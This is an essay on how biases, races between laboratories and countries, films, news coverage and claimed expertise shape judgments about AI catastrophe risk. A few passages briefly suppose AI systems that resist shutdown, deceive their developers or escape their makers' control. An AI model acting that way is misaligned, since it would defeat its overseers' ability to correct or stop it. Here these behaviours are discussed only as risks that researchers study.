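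Outsiders are more likely to be misled. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. If Coxon is right, an official who watches developers for signs of alarm will see less alarm than they feel. But public warnings are no longer rare. Mills also quotes the head of Anthropic's alignment work publicly endorsing the view that development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

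Diffusion of responsibility could continue after everyone has spoken up. Engineers may leave a release decision to the safety team, the safety team to executives, and executives to regulators. This is hard to tell apart from more ordinary reasons for inaction, such as having no authority over the release, disagreeing about the danger, or not wanting to lose a salary.

### When one optimist is enough

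AI companies also face the opposite problem, in which one party acts when it should have waited. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. Both decisions may have been right, since the models were different. But when each company judges the risk for itself, the most optimistic one can expose everyone to it.

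Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze this situation. Suppose that ten laboratories could each release a similar system, that releasing it would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If N laboratories judge independently and each has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one releases the system is

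1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

This can happen even if no laboratory is biased, greedy or careless. In the model, each laboratory wants the best outcome for everyone and estimates the value of a release with random error, as likely to guess too low as too high. Whether the system is released depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high even though the average of all the estimates may be close to the truth. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

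The 40 percent figure holds only if the laboratories' errors are independent. If all ten laboratories used the same tests and shared the same blind spots, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would be 5 percent. Real laboratories probably fall between these extremes.

The unilateralist's curse also depends on each laboratory acting on its own estimate without considering what the others' restraint implies. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a careful laboratory would reason that its choice matters only if nobody else releases the system, in which case the others may have seen a danger that it missed.

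In the post's example, 15 people must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each has a 75 percent chance of judging correctly whether publication would be good. If they all follow their own judgment, the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper is about 99 percent (1 − 0.75¹⁵). If they take into account that the others have not published, the best strategy for a person who favors publication is to publish only about 15 percent of the time. That lowers the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper to about 43 percent, but it also creates an 18 percent chance that nobody publishes a good one. A majority vote would make both errors far less likely.

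Bostrom and colleagues likewise favor voting or deferring to an existing institution when people can coordinate. Under a rule they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought", a laboratory could go on believing its system is safe while accepting a group decision not to release it. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the following February, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines.

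A norm against acting alone would also have silenced some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, such as Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, as many others could have done. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

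The reverse of the curse occurs when everyone has to agree. Suppose ten laboratories are considering a beneficial pause that works only if all of them join, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one refuses is again 40 percent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Forbidding companies to act alone therefore reduces reckless releases, but requiring everyone's consent can block useful safety measures.

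### Why hawks may be too persuasive

In the unilateralist's curse, the parties disagree but want the same thing. Rivals also have to judge each other's intentions, so individual biases can do more harm. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, argue that almost all the biases found in recent psychological research favor suspicion and aggression in a conflict. As a result, a leader who hears from a hawk and a dove will find the hawk more convincing than the hawk's arguments justify, though they do not claim that hawks are usually wrong.

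When people explain someone else's behavior, they give too much weight to character and too little to circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In a classic experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and assumed that the essays reflected the writers' real opinions, even when they knew the writers hadn't chosen their side. With a disliked rival, people make this error only about hostile acts. In interviews across the Middle East, political activists attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character and their friendly acts to circumstances, so neither kind of behavior could improve the activists' opinion of them.

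Leaders may also think their own good intentions are obvious. During the Korean War, American-led forces advanced toward the Chinese border. The US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, later wrote that China could have had no evidence that these forces posed a threat. China had warned that it would intervene, and it then sent almost 800,000 troops.

Other biases make agreements harder to reach. In one experiment that Kahneman and Renshon cite, Israeli Jews thought less of an Israeli peace plan when they believed it came from Palestinians. Losses also tend to feel larger than equal gains, so if two countries each give up 10 percent of their weapons, both may feel they gave up more than they received.

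Overconfidence can then make fighting look attractive. Kahneman and Renshon observe that wars generally happen when the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. That alone is weak evidence of bias, because even if leaders made only random errors, wars would still tend to start when both sides happened to be too optimistic. This is the same selection effect as in the unilateralist's curse. Better evidence comes from an experimental war game in which participants predicted beforehand how well they would do. Most were too optimistic, and those who made unprovoked attacks were especially overoptimistic, although the link between optimism and attacking was statistically significant only for men.

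Leaders seldom decide alone, but groups may not correct these errors. In three large experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) found that groups were about as biased as individuals.

Still, the list of hawkish biases depends on which biases are counted, and several well-known ones favor caution. People tend to stick with the status quo, which in peacetime means peace. They also tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble worth slightly more on average, such as $850 over a 90 percent chance of $1,000. Fear of loss can make a government reluctant to give up territory, but also reluctant to start a war in which it might lose more. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations, and that in the 1930s European politicians should have paid more attention to Hitler's character and less to Germany's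 circumstances. Because most of the experiments they rely on did not involve conflict, Kahneman and Renshon offer the biases as hypotheses for historians to check case by case.

### The missile gap

Historians can compare American fears of a "missile gap" with the facts. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American officials and politicians believed that it was pulling ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Early that year, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have well over 100 such missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had.

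The estimate was wrong, but the reasons are less clear. Analysts had little information and assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. This fits Kahneman and Renshon's argument, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had also boasted about his missiles, and the US Air Force had an interest in high estimates. American intelligence has also underestimated the Soviet Union. In 1949 it thought that the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

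### The race between the United States and China

Talk of an AI race can lead to the same kinds of mistake. In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which described the United States as competing for global dominance in AI. Three days later, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. An American hawk could dismiss Li's proposal as an attempt to slow the leader down, and a Chinese hawk could take the American plan as proof that the United States would never accept limits. Either might be right, but if a hawk would dismiss any proposal from the other side, the dismissal isn't evidence about that proposal's merits.

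*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that by March 2026 competition was intensifying both between companies and between the two countries, and that executives feared they would lose the lead if they held back. Their fear had some basis. The US Defense Department had just cut its use of Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply chain risk, in a dispute over what Anthropic would refuse on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. This shows how quickly a competitor can take a company's place, though not that OpenAI was less careful, since it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

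A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that AI companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. If every company or country believes its rivals are less responsible than itself, most must be wrong about at least some of them. The attribution error would produce such beliefs, since each party knows the pressures behind its own shortcuts but blames its rivals' shortcuts on recklessness. No study has measured whether American or Chinese officials make this error about each other's AI programs.

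Correcting a misperception helps only if the misperception drives the race. The table gives invented values for how one country might rate four outcomes. In the first column, the country prefers restraint if its rival also shows restraint. In the second, it prefers to race whatever its rival does, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome | Value if mistrust drives the race | Value in a prisoner's dilemma |
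|---|---|---|
| Both countries restrain themselves | 10 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 6 | 12 |
| Both countries race | 3 | 3 |
| This country restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the rival will hold back. With the values in the first column, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 6q + 3(1 − q), so restraint is better if q is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. A government that should put q at 60 percent but puts it at 30 percent because of hawkish biases will race by mistake. If both governments do this, each will get 3 instead of 10. Better information about each other's intentions could prevent this mistake.

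With the payoffs in the second column, racing is better by at least 2 points at every value of q. Two governments that understood each other perfectly would still race, so telling them about their biases would not help. To avoid a race, they would need to change the payoffs, for example with inspections and penalties that reduce the gain from cheating from 12 to 6.

Which column fits AI depends largely on how dangerous AI is. If the first country to build a very powerful system could control it and use it to dominate its rival, racing alone might be worth 12. If the system would probably escape its makers' control, winning the race would be worth much less, perhaps less than nothing. Two officials can therefore agree about China's intentions and still disagree about whether to race, if only one of them expects the winner to keep control.

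## How films, fiction and news shape beliefs about AI risk

Officials and voters judging whether people could lose control of a powerful AI system have no real case to recall, but many have seen a fictional one. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer starts a nuclear war and then builds robots to hunt down the survivors. Such a film could distort people's judgment of the risk even if nobody treats it as a prediction.

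In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky described the error of drawing conclusions about the real world from events invented for a story. He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half of the time. Few viewers seemed to believe the films, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the war in the *Terminator* series. Still, people asked, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?", as if the war had happened in some other country.

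### From a story to a judgment

Suppose a legislator who has seen *The Terminator* has to judge how dangerous AI is. The film could affect that judgment in four steps:

1. The film comes to mind before anything else, because it is vivid and no real example competes with it.
2. The legislator takes the film as a starting point and adjusts it, perhaps by expecting fewer robots or a later date, but does not adjust it enough.
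3. The film's details make the whole story seem more plausible, although each added detail makes it less probable.
4. The legislator asks whether something like the film will happen, and never considers other ways in which AI could cause harm.

Availability, anchoring and the conjunction fallacy could produce the first three steps. Storytellers can hardly avoid adding details, because they have to specify what happens. In Yudkowsky's parody of a story that gives probabilities instead, the hero enters an alien spacecraft with a 30 percent probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20 percent of carrying a crowbar and 45 percent of carrying a black disc from Stonehenge.

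Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of other people's stories was that they stop people from using their own imagination. Suppose AI could turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and each piece of evidence rules out half of the remaining ones. Eight pieces of evidence would leave four possibilities, and two more would leave one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to find the few possibilities worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step, and even a well-argued "no" leaves the other 1,023 possibilities unexamined.

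Yudkowsky's evidence for this was thin. He relied on his own conversations, including one in which he caught himself defending a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as though the man had existed. He also mentioned research in which glimpsing a single word shifted people's probability estimates. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many such experiments, so his argument needs evidence about films themselves.

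### What makes a good story

In 2002, Bostrom suggested that people overestimate the probability of futures that would make a good story, because films and novels have made those futures familiar. He called this good-story bias. Hardly any film shows humanity going extinct without warning. Bostrom thought such an extinction might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch, so people may dismiss it as far-fetched.

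Correcting for the bias means lowering estimates of dramatic catastrophes and raising estimates of dull ones. Bostrom thought this might raise the estimate of total risk, but it could also lower it. Someone might give a robot war a 3 percent chance and a quiet extinction 1 percent, for a total of 4 percent. Correcting those figures to 1 and 4 percent would raise the total to 5 percent, but correcting them to 1 and 2 percent would lower it to 3 percent.

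Films about AI tend to differ in four ways from the dangers that worry researchers:

- The machines are malicious. A real system could cause a disaster without hating anyone, simply by pursuing a goal that its developers had specified badly.
- The machines look human, although a dangerous program could run on ordinary servers.
- There is a visible war. Yudkowsky contrasts the long struggle in such films with a far more intelligent system that might win almost at once.
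- Someone saves humanity at the last minute. A reader commenting on *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (Wei Dai, 2010), a LessWrong post, observed that the killer robot in *Terminator 2* would really have succeeded the moment it had a clear view of its target.

Fictional machines often look human because film and television need bodies, and the easiest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it, according to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). The report notes exceptions, such as Iain M. Banks's novels, in which benevolent AI systems without human bodies govern society. It summarizes four workshops with more than 150 experts, concentrates on the English-speaking West, and is not a systematic review. In Japan, fictional robots are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon, according to the Royal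 Society's press release about the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018).

Films get some things right about AI risk. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, discussed at one workshop, identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme in films about AI. Loss of control is also a central worry in research on existential risk.

Film conventions can lead some people to fear the wrong machines, because they picture an armed robot, and others to dismiss a warning about AI because it resembles a film. But the resemblance is not evidence against the warning. A film's existence would be evidence about the level of danger only if that level affected how likely writers were to make the film. Writers mostly choose plots that entertain, so the existence of *The Terminator* should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

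### What audiences take from films

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots*. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 25 percent mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. The survey also presented eight common ideas about AI, including that it might enable computers to become more powerful than people. Forty-four percent had heard this idea before, 30 percent thought it likely to come true and 16 percent thought it unlikely. Cave and colleagues labeled the idea "Uprising", but people could think it likely without expecting a revolt.

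For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. Fiction came up far more often than in the British survey, with 50 students mentioning science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it too. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. The interviews lasted at least half an hour and included a request to imagine a very negative future, which probably explains much of the difference.

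Most of the students thought that films exaggerate something real. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. The students typically expected milder versions of the problems in films, or placed the worst ones 100 to 200 years away. People who started from a film and adjusted would give answers like these, but the interviews can't show what the students would have expected without films. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, but did not measure how often this happens.

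Students also described bad futures in much more detail than good ones, which they mostly imagined as a more convenient version of the present. In the later interviews, they relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI.

In an article for the politics website Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe an experiment on whether films affect opinion. For the study, published in 2018, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They also asked which popular films and series people had seen, including several with killer robots. Half of the sample answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave their opinion. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's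 answers.

Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder made their opposition stronger. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot stories influence devoted fans but not the general public.

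The link between viewing and opposition may instead arise because people who distrust machines enjoy films about dangerous ones. The fans' reaction to the reminder is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But an effect in one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than an effect in the whole sample. The experiment also tested only the effect of a reminder. If most Americans had already absorbed the idea of killer robots, one more mention would change little, even if the films had strongly influenced them over the years.

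Carpenter had earlier questioned whether films push opinion in a single direction. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, a 2013 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, she pointed out that American science fiction also contains many benign armed robots, which people seem to forget when they worry about autonomous weapons.

Other researchers have tested the effects of stories experimentally. In a study by Appel and colleagues, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer, though not necessarily more accurate, idea of humanoid robots than people who watched a different film. In the three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. Fiction can evidently change attitudes, but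 these experiments concerned robots and politics rather than the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### News and repetition

Readers have more reason to believe a news report than a film, so the balance of coverage matters. Researchers measure it by content analysis, classifying large numbers of articles or headlines. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed 30 years of *New York Times* articles, up to 2016, and found that coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of it grew in the later years. After the release of ChatGPT, Roe and Perkins studied British headlines. Citing that study, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) write in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that alarmist coverage often matches themes of existential risk. The two analyses cover different countries and periods, so both may be right,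 but neither can show what readers came to believe.

Coverage may also affect belief through repetition alone. People tend to find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate plausible statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7. Ratings of new statements stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

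Roy-Stang and Davies report that repeating a statement can make people believe it more, even when it contradicts what they already know, and that people underestimate this effect on themselves. They therefore expect headlines about doom to raise people's estimates of the danger from AI, and companies' repeated assurances of safety to lower them, regardless of the evidence.

They tested neither prediction. The students in 1977 were also judging statements they had no stake in, so repetition might affect belief in a disputed claim about extinction differently. And repetition is sometimes good evidence. Ten newspapers that each investigated a claim support it more than one does. The error is to give the same weight to ten newspapers that reprinted one press release.

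### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics agree that stories about extinction are persuasive but object that they draw attention away from problems AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about advanced AI contain vivid thought experiments that are easy to talk about, but that this does not make their subject the greatest risk.

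Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in 2024 with three online experiments on 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short opening texts, all about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated various outcomes on some or all of three measures: AI's capability to cause them, their likelihood, and the size of their impact.

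The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses. With a 5 percent threshold and no real effects, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
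|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
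| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

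The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result to support its title claim. It also quotes Hoes's announcement of the study, which contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". Someone who uses that phrase probably did not set out to defend warnings about extinction, which makes the finding a little more credible.

However, a participant can give both kinds of harm the highest rating, while a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. Swoboda and colleagues looked at policy and public debate and concluded that attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. That is reassuring but not decisive. The release of ChatGPT drew attention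 to every aspect of AI, so present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had talked about extinction.

### When fiction reaches officials

Popular culture influenced how policymakers thought about security during the Cold War, according to research that Reynolds (2023) mentions in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Accounts by the people involved usually support a more modest claim. In October 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to deter a nuclear war, but deterrence was already his policy.

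*WarGames* (1983), a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war, may have had more effect. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked his top general whether this could really happen, and the general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. If Kaplan's account is right, the film prompted Reagan's question, but the policy was based on specialists' answers rather than fictional evidence.

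In 2023 the Associated Press reported that President Joe Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain before he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed did not say in that remark that the film led to the order.

Paul Scharre, a former US Defense Department official, writes that he is "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films affect discussion of autonomous weapons (from his book, quoted by the Estonian research institute ICDS, 2018). He is well placed to report what people say in these discussions, but he only wonders whether they would fear such weapons without the films. Carpenter argues that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening.

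Officials can also plan for a film-like event without having got the idea from a film. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism at the expense of emergency services. Schneier's phrase describes only what the plans looked like.

### What a story can do that statistics cannot

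People on flood plains may underreact because they cannot picture a flood larger than any they have seen. If so, a story might help them picture one, while statistics about past floods will not. In his LessWrong post, Wei Dai argues that fiction can provide insight even when it provides little evidence. By insight he mainly means a possibility that the reader had never considered and should not treat as negligible. Fiction can provide this because people, unlike a mind with unlimited computing power, have not already thought of every possibility. *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) adds that fiction lets people rehearse, and reports that its author's reactions to imaginary existential catastrophes still inform real decisions.

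This defense is compatible with Yudkowsky's criticism, because a reader can take a possibility from a novel and look elsewhere for its probability. Fiction still offers a skewed selection of possibilities, since writers leave out the dull ones. One reader replied to Wei Dai that in a sane world, people would get such ideas from serious analysis of the future, not from storytelling.

Some forecasters present their forecasts as stories. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group that included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the development of superhuman AI month by month and has two endings. JD Vance, the US vice president, said in an interview the following month that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. His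 answer does not show whether the scenario changed his mind.

A forecast written as a story differs from a film because its writers are supposed to choose events for their probability rather than their entertainment value. They can also give dates, state their assumptions and publish the estimates behind the story, as the *AI 2027* team did, so that others can find mistakes.

But a scenario follows only one path, and Yudkowsky notes that a list of alternatives makes an awkward prophecy. Each uncertain claim in the scenario also lowers the chance that the whole story will come true. A reader who forgets this may trust the details more than those of a film, because the writers meant them seriously. The reader can ask the writers how likely the outcome is with the details removed. For *AI 2027*, this is the chance that people lose control of an AI system by a certain date, in any country and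 by any route. A vivid detail in the scenario should not raise that estimate, which would not be refuted if the detail turned out to be wrong.

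## Claimed expertise and the record of expert forecasts

Readers of a scenario such as *AI 2027* can check its arithmetic but have to take much of the rest on trust. How much they should trust it depends on what its writers are experts in. Building AI systems, forecasting, and studying catastrophic risk are different skills, and a person can be very good at one and poor at the others.

### What an expert on AI catastrophe would know

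An engineer who trains large models knows what they can do today and which methods are improving. That knowledge helps the engineer judge whether a system could deceive its developers, but not whether governments would stop a dangerous project. A good forecaster can turn mixed evidence into a probability, but usually earned their reputation on questions that were answered within a year or two. A specialist in catastrophic risk knows the arguments and the history of accidents, but never learns whether their own estimates of extinction risk were right.

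Any estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction depends on all of this knowledge. Yudkowsky gave the example of a committee assessing a possible physics disaster. The committee needs physicists, but he thought that someone on it should also know the history of mistakes in physics calculations. Ideally, one person would have both kinds of knowledge. He doubted that a scholar of biases who could not read the equations could check the work of physicists who knew nothing about biases.

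People cannot always learn from experience how skilled they are. Yudkowsky describes a company recruiter who concludes that he is a good judge of candidates because he remembers that many of the people he hired did well. He never sees how the people he rejected would have performed, and commentators on AI catastrophe get even less feedback.

### How people gain authority they have not earned

In a 2019 article, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts' passing judgment on questions in fields where they lack expertise. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, but controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit.

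People who make claims outside their own field may not realize how much they are missing. Yudkowsky once met a lawyer who had invented his own theory of physics and saw no need for years of study. Yudkowsky asked whether he would advise a friend to argue his own court case, and the lawyer fell silent. He knew that physics was difficult, but apparently had never considered that it might be as difficult as law.

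Ballantyne does not conclude that everyone should keep to one field, because many important questions need evidence from several. AI catastrophe is one of them, so almost anyone who estimates its probability is trespassing in at least one field. A computer scientist who predicts how China will respond to a treaty is outside their field, and so is a political scientist who predicts what the next model will be able to do. Listeners can reasonably expect each of them to say which parts of their estimate rest on their own knowledge and whom they relied on for the rest.

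Audiences can make trespassing worse through the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities seem better. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a soldier highly for physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence, leadership and character, to a degree Thorndike found implausible. A Nobel Prize or a fortune made in business may similarly make someone's opinions about AI seem more credible. Such success is some evidence of intelligence and hard work, but it does not show that the person has studied AI.

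Journalists and broadcasters also have reasons to prefer confident guests. In a 2005 study of 284 political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that those the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), says in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that forecasters "often make lousy pundits" because they seldom give a yes or no answer. A program that invites one guest who is sure of doom and another who is sure of safety will give viewers a poor idea of what most specialists think.

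### The Dunning-Kruger effect

People often explain misplaced confidence with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that unskilled people overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their own mistakes. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humor, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Those in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low.

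Critics argue that much of this pattern is a statistical artifact. If everyone guessed that they were at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overrate themselves by nearly 50 points. The top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underrate themselves by nearly 30. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the skilled people in this example know no more about their own ability than the unskilled ones do.

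Luck on the test adds to the pattern, because some people in the bottom quarter had a bad day and their self-ratings are more accurate than their scores suggest. Later studies that tried to remove these artifacts reached different conclusions about how much of the effect remains. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski found little sign of it in people's estimates of their own intelligence. A year later, Rachel Jansen and colleagues found that low performers were somewhat worse at telling whether their answers were right.

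Many people with low scores do think they did well, but it is doubtful that this is because they know too little to notice their mistakes. Accusing an opponent of the Dunning-Kruger effect is therefore a weak argument, especially about AI catastrophe, where no existing test could rank the two sides by skill.

### Applying the same tests to both sides

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilization, while LeCun has put the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent. All three know a great deal about how such systems work, so a listener can't choose between them by their credentials and has to compare their arguments.

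Some of the most alarmed writers have no formal qualifications in the subject. Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, admits that he made an early mistake of the kind he later warned about. He once said there was a 90 percent chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. By 2006 he called that statement "complete gibberish", because he could not say where the numbers had come from or why he had thought he could produce such a narrow range.

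Self-taught safety writers can reply that a new field has no credentials to earn. When Yudkowsky started, no university taught the subject, and he came across the research on bias by accident. The lack of a degree is therefore weak evidence against these writers, but this does not show that they are right. Much of the subject also belongs to older fields with their own standards, so claims about machine learning should satisfy machine-learning researchers, and claims about arms control should satisfy people who study treaties.

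Commentators who dismiss the risk deserve the same scrutiny. A successful engineer might say that people can always switch off a dangerous system. Safety researchers have examined this claim in detail, and their main objection is that a capable system might have reasons to prevent a shutdown. The engineer may be right, but ought to know this objection, because experience building systems does not answer it.

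### Mistakes by real experts

Qualified people can also be badly wrong in their own field. Yudkowsky recalls that the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth was less than 40 million years old. The agreement between these calculations made his answer look more secure than it was, and the Earth is in fact about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin did not know that nuclear reactions power the Sun, or that slowly moving rock carries heat up from deep inside the Earth.

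In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a chain reaction in uranium could power a bomb. Enrico Fermi, who three years later led the team that built the first nuclear reactor, replied, "Nuts!" Yudkowsky presents this as an expert refusing to investigate. Szilard later recalled that Fermi explained he saw only a remote possibility, which he put at about 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if it means that people may die of it. Fermi's probability may have been reasonable for the time, so his mistake was perhaps treating a 10 percent chance of a new kind of bomb as too small to matter.

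The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, described earlier, made a different kind of mistake. In Yudkowsky's words, they "correctly solved the wrong equation", so checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the lithium reaction they had left out. The fallout zone was larger than expected, and at least one person died in it.

These cases show that expert calculations can fail, but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose them for the experts' errors and thousands of correct calculations are not well known. Experts have also overestimated progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such errors are not a reason to trust amateurs over experts. Geologists doubted Kelvin's figure because of evidence from rocks, and other scientists found what was wrong with his calculations.

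### Why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on AI. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

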